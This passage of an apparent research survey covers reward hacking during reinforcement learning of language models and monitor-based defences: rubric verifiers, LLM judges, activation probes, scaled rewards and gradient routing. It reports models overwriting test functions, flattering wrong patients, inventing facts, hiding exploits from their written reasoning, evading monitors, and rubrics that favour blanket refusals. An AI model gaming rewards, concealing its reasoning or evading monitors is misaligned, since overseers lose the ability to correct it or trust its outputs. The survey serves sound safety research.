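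The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both verifiers made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or when the answer contained a related idea instead of the required one. A stronger verifier from another developer and the panel may therefore both have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

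A panel of three large models is expensive to run, so the researchers also tested a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy internalizes the rubric's criteria. The signal tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifier, the signal stopped improving at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

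Better verification did not fix flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

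The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should include and only 8.6% on errors or faults it should avoid. Over training, the policy met more of the criteria for things to include (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of those for faults to avoid. Its answers became longer and included more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, and each setup had only one run. The verdicts without rubrics are also not ground truth, since LLM judges can be biased by length. HealthBench may not have shown the decline because it also uses rubrics, with 76% of their weight on things to include.

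Gupta and Joshi also conclude that a better verifier cannot repair a bad rubric. They report that policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with reference answers.

A safety rubric is likely to have the opposite imbalance, with most of its weight on things an answer must not contain, which favours blanket refusals.

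## Penalising or isolating detected exploitation

Developers can also leave the grader as it is and add a second model, a *monitor*, that estimates whether an answer earned its score in an unintended way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the reasoning that stronger models, such as o3-mini, wrote during coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can reveal far more exploitation than checking only a model's actions and outputs.

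To stop the policy from learning a detected exploit, developers have to change how it learns from the flagged answer. They can subtract from the answer's reward, drop the answer from training, scale its reward down, or confine what the policy learns from it to parameters that they later delete.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains two honest solutions, one exploit that the monitor flags, one that it misses, and four failures. The failures get a reward of 0 and the other four answers get 1. The table shows the advantages under GRPO.

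| Treatment of the flagged exploit | Its advantage | Advantage of the missed exploit and of each honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract 1 from its reward | −0.77 | 1.29 |
| Drop it | none | 1.15 |
| Multiply its reward by 0.2 | −0.43 | 1.28 |
| Confine its update to removable parameters | 1.14, in those parameters only | 1.14 |

Under every treatment, the missed exploit gains as much as an honest solution. It also gains more than it would without a monitor, because the flagged exploit no longer raises the group's mean as much. A monitor's value in training therefore depends on how easily the policy can find exploits that the monitor misses.

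### Random and predictable errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to exploit its reward without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it.

- In the coding environment, the policy solves programming problems, but it can also replace the function that runs the tests.
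- In medical chat, each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. Matching a physician's answer earns 1, and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5.
- In biography writing, the reward depends on the number of facts, the proportion that are true and the overall quality. The policy can raise it by inventing details.

The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Every run included a KL penalty, yet all the unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems ended in exploitation.

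Two kinds of monitor were tested. One was a probe of the policy's internal activations, trained on examples from other tasks. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. When either monitor flagged an answer, the policy lost reward.

Most of the coding runs with these simple penalties still ended in exploitation. The policies learned to make exploits look legitimate to the judge and to shift the activations the probe read. Policies trained with the judge were only slightly better than the original model at solving problems honestly, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

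To test whether the pattern of a monitor's errors matters separately from their number, Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing exploitation and at preserving what the policy learned about the task.

In the coding environment, passing the tests earns a reward of 3 and code that compiles earns 0.5. An exploit therefore earns 3.5 if it goes undetected, or 0.5 if a monitor catches it and 3 is deducted. If the monitor catches a random 90% of exploits, any kind of exploit earns 0.8 on average. Honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time earn more, about 1.25 on average, even if the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of them.

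Now suppose that exploits come in ten equally common forms, and a monitor always catches nine of them and never the tenth. Like the random monitor, it catches 90% of exploits before training, so an accuracy test would not distinguish the two. But the tenth form always earns 3.5, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt. As training makes this form more common, the share of exploits that the monitor catches falls towards zero.

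With random errors, the same arithmetic gives a threshold. If the monitor's accuracy is *a* and the policy solves a share *s* of the problems, an honest attempt earns more than an exploit when

*a* > 1 − *s*/2.

At a solution rate of 35%, the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time. The artificial monitor is only 70% accurate, so its result reflects the real monitors' poor performance more than its own good performance.

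Evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%.

### Which changes helped

Easier problems reduced exploitation with and without a monitor. Replacing some of the standard problems with easier ones raised the original model's success rate from 20% to 49% and cut the share of unmonitored runs that ended in exploitation from 100% to 60%. This fits the threshold above, since a policy that succeeds more often has less to gain from exploits. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems probably prevented some exploitation rather than just delaying it.

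More capable judges also helped, although all the judges had similar accuracy before training. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Small or rare penalties did not reduce exploitation. Across the setups, fewer runs ended in exploitation as the penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). But strong penalties encouraged policies to evade the probe. When the researchers doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with policies that gave only wrong answers.

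With a probe, dropping flagged answers worked better than penalising them. A dropped answer does not push the policy away from whatever the probe detects, and the policies' activations did not shift to evade the probe. The policies still exploited errors that the probe had made from the start. Dropping answers brought no benefit with the judge.

A probe trained on exploits from three unmonitored coding runs completely prevented exploitation when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed exploitation in runs with new seeds, but the activations in those runs shifted about as much as with the original probe. The policies were therefore learning to evade the probe, even though exploitation had not taken over.

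Wong and colleagues then combined several changes in the other two environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more exploits, added easier prompts, and used either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped answers. In medical chat, both versions reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

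In biography writing, the improved judge reduced fabrication by 86 points, although the simple version had not reduced it at all. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of exploits in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

These results come from a single small model and from loopholes the researchers knew in advance. The researchers also set the judge's threshold using examples from each environment, which a developer looking for unknown exploits would not have.

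Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, reports better results for a monitor that reads activations. Qu built the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without examples of the model's own exploits, and it still detected exploitation after reinforcement learning had made exploitation more common. If the monitor did not affect the reward, this test was easier than those by Wong and colleagues, because training did not reward the policy for evading the monitor. Qu also used the monitor to guide training, which reduced exploitation and produced more honest solutions than unguided training.

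### Penalties on written reasoning

The policies that Wong and colleagues trained wrote no reasoning before answering. When a policy does reason in writing, a penalty can train it to stop mentioning its exploits while still using them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google reports that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

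If those features track the number of exploits, there were 126 exploits by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore seems to have changed what the model wrote much more than how it behaved. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant. This supports attributing the change to the penalty, though the evidence is limited to one small run and one comparison.

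*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalising the reasoning could make it less informative, as could rewards that grade both the reasoning and the answer, like Qwen3Guard's. This matters because written reasoning can reveal exploits that are hard to see in the output, as Baker and colleagues found.

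Grading only the final answer doesn't entirely remove the risk. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains how a penalty on the answer can also affect the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Training that rewards such answers therefore reinforces such reasoning too.

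### Scaling down suspicious rewards

A monitor may be harder to evade if it has been trained against a policy that is itself trained to evade it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor in two stages to protect a learned reward model, which stays fixed throughout.

In the first stage, a policy called the *Hacker* looks for answers that score well on the reward model, while a small classifier called the *Auditor* learns to recognise its exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and returns a probability *A* that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker earns

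*R* + λ log *A*,

where *R* is the reward model's score and λ sets the weight of evasion. Since log *A* is strongly negative for an answer that the Auditor recognises as an exploit, the Hacker has to find exploits that the Auditor misses. A KL penalty keeps its text plausible.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so the Auditor needs suitable examples to learn from. Beigi and colleagues look for answers that outscore the one people preferred, but whose activations differ from a rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The usual direction is from the rejected answer's activations to the preferred answer's. The researchers also keep earlier exploits that fooled the Auditor and retrain it on them so that it does not forget them.

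In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the scaled reward

*R* × *A*^γ,

where γ sets how severely suspicion lowers the reward. The best value was 2 or 3, depending on the task. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the average *A* was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, answers with those probabilities keep 79% and 4% of their rewards. The formula only makes sense for positive rewards, because scaling down a negative reward would raise it.

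The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In one, the policy could earn reward by agreeing with users who were wrong. In the other, it could game visible programming tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gamed tests | Solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
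| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward scaled by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Scaling the reward prevented most of the increase in sycophancy while preserving almost all of the gain in helpfulness. It also did better than adversarial training of the reward model on the same Hacker's exploits, so better examples alone do not explain the improvement. Exploitation of programming tests was still almost five times as common as before training.

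On high-scoring answers, the Auditor's false-positive and false-negative rates were between 4.4% and 8.6%. It did worse in a second test, where its chance of ranking a genuine answer above an exploit averaged 0.82 over three tasks. The error rates in the first test imply a chance of at least 0.85 on that test's answers, so the second test must have used answers that were harder to tell apart.

Reading the reward model's activations has an advantage over reading the policy's, because training changes the policy but not the reward model. The policy can therefore influence what the Auditor reads only through the text it writes. But Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor, assuming that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. The scaled reward still rises with *A*, so the new policy also gains from fooling the Auditor and can still exploit any predictable error the Hacker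 missed.

The Auditor also needs examples of the right kind of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced padding almost as well as one trained on padding, but transfer to and from programming was much weaker. A developer protecting a safety classifier would probably have to train a Hacker against it, and would need access to its activations.

### Confining exploits to removable parameters

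Penalties and scaled rewards both reward the policy for evading the monitor. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, GRAFT, that avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged. GRAFT uses the monitor only to decide which parameters an answer can update.

The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. Both are active while the policy writes its answers. An answer that the monitor does not flag updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, at double strength, so the policy as a whole learns from it at about the normal rate. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

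For part of the training, they also used and updated the retain adapter by itself, because the policy would eventually have to work without the forget adapter. They call this *anchor* training.

GRAFT was tested on an arithmetic game with Qwen3-8B. The model had to reach a target number using each of several given numbers once, and return both a solution and the code to test that solution. It could cheat by making the test always pass, removing the rule about using each number once, or changing the problem. The monitor caught every case where the model made the test always pass, but no cases of the other two exploits. Anchor training used separate programming problems that allowed no exploits.

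With a reward penalty, the policy stopped making the test always pass but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. Changing the penalty's size made little difference. The monitor would have reported no exploitation.

During training with GRAFT, up to 38% of the full policy's answers made the test always pass. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, only 1.6% of answers contained any exploit, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. On a version of the game that allowed no exploits, the success rate was 79.2%, up from 60.2% before training (the main text reports a gain of about 16 points). The method depended on keeping the updates separate, since about 22% of answers still contained exploits when the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one.

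The monitor missed two of the three kinds of cheating, so those exploits could update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons the final policy did not learn them.

One explanation is that the policy had little to gain from a new exploit while it could already earn full reward with the detected one. In the arithmetic game, the undetected kinds of exploit did not become more common during training. A penalty pushes the policy toward other exploits, because it removes the reward for the detected one and leaves the others as the easiest way to score.

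The forget adapter may also learn a general tendency to exploit. If this tendency already makes the policy likely to produce undetected exploits, each one causes only a small update. Alternatively, an undetected exploit may mainly strengthen existing features in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. The researchers have little direct evidence for either explanation, but the first cannot account for all their results.

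In some of the six small environments, the policy kept using undetected exploits throughout training, but deleting the forget adapter still removed most of them. In one of these environments, the reward included a bonus for any of four filler words, but the monitor recognised only three. Penalising or dropping flagged answers taught the policy to use the fourth. Across all six environments, GRAFT left less exploitation than any other method tested.

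Ward and colleagues also tried the method without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on examples of coding work, half of which contained exploits, and labelled only a fifth of the exploits. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did. A model trained on data without any exploits cheated on about 30% of the tasks and solved about as many honestly. The difference was unclear without that prompt, and they ran each method only once.

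GRAFT often results in lower task performance than a reward penalty does. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so the policy may store useful skills in the forget adapter and lose them when the researchers delete it. If the full policy starts to exploit every prompt, it also stops producing honest solutions for the retain adapter to learn from. Anchor training limits these losses. Without it, task performance fell to almost zero in two of the six small environments but hardly changed in the arithmetic game.

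The method also depends on detected exploits having something in common with undetected ones. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, and the researchers chose settings in which penalties were known to fail. A related attempt without labelled exploits, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026), suppressed only about 63% of exploitation, so even a monitor with gaps seems to help considerably.

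For a safety classifier, the monitor could be a second classifier that flags harmful answers the first one passes. Many of its flags might be false alarms, as they were when Qwen3Guard disagreed with Jev. Penalising a false alarm teaches the policy to avoid a good answer. With GRAFT, the policy still learns from that answer during training but loses what it learned when the developers delete the forget adapter.

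Developers can also combine the two approaches. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. They applied a penalty during anchor training in the six small environments.
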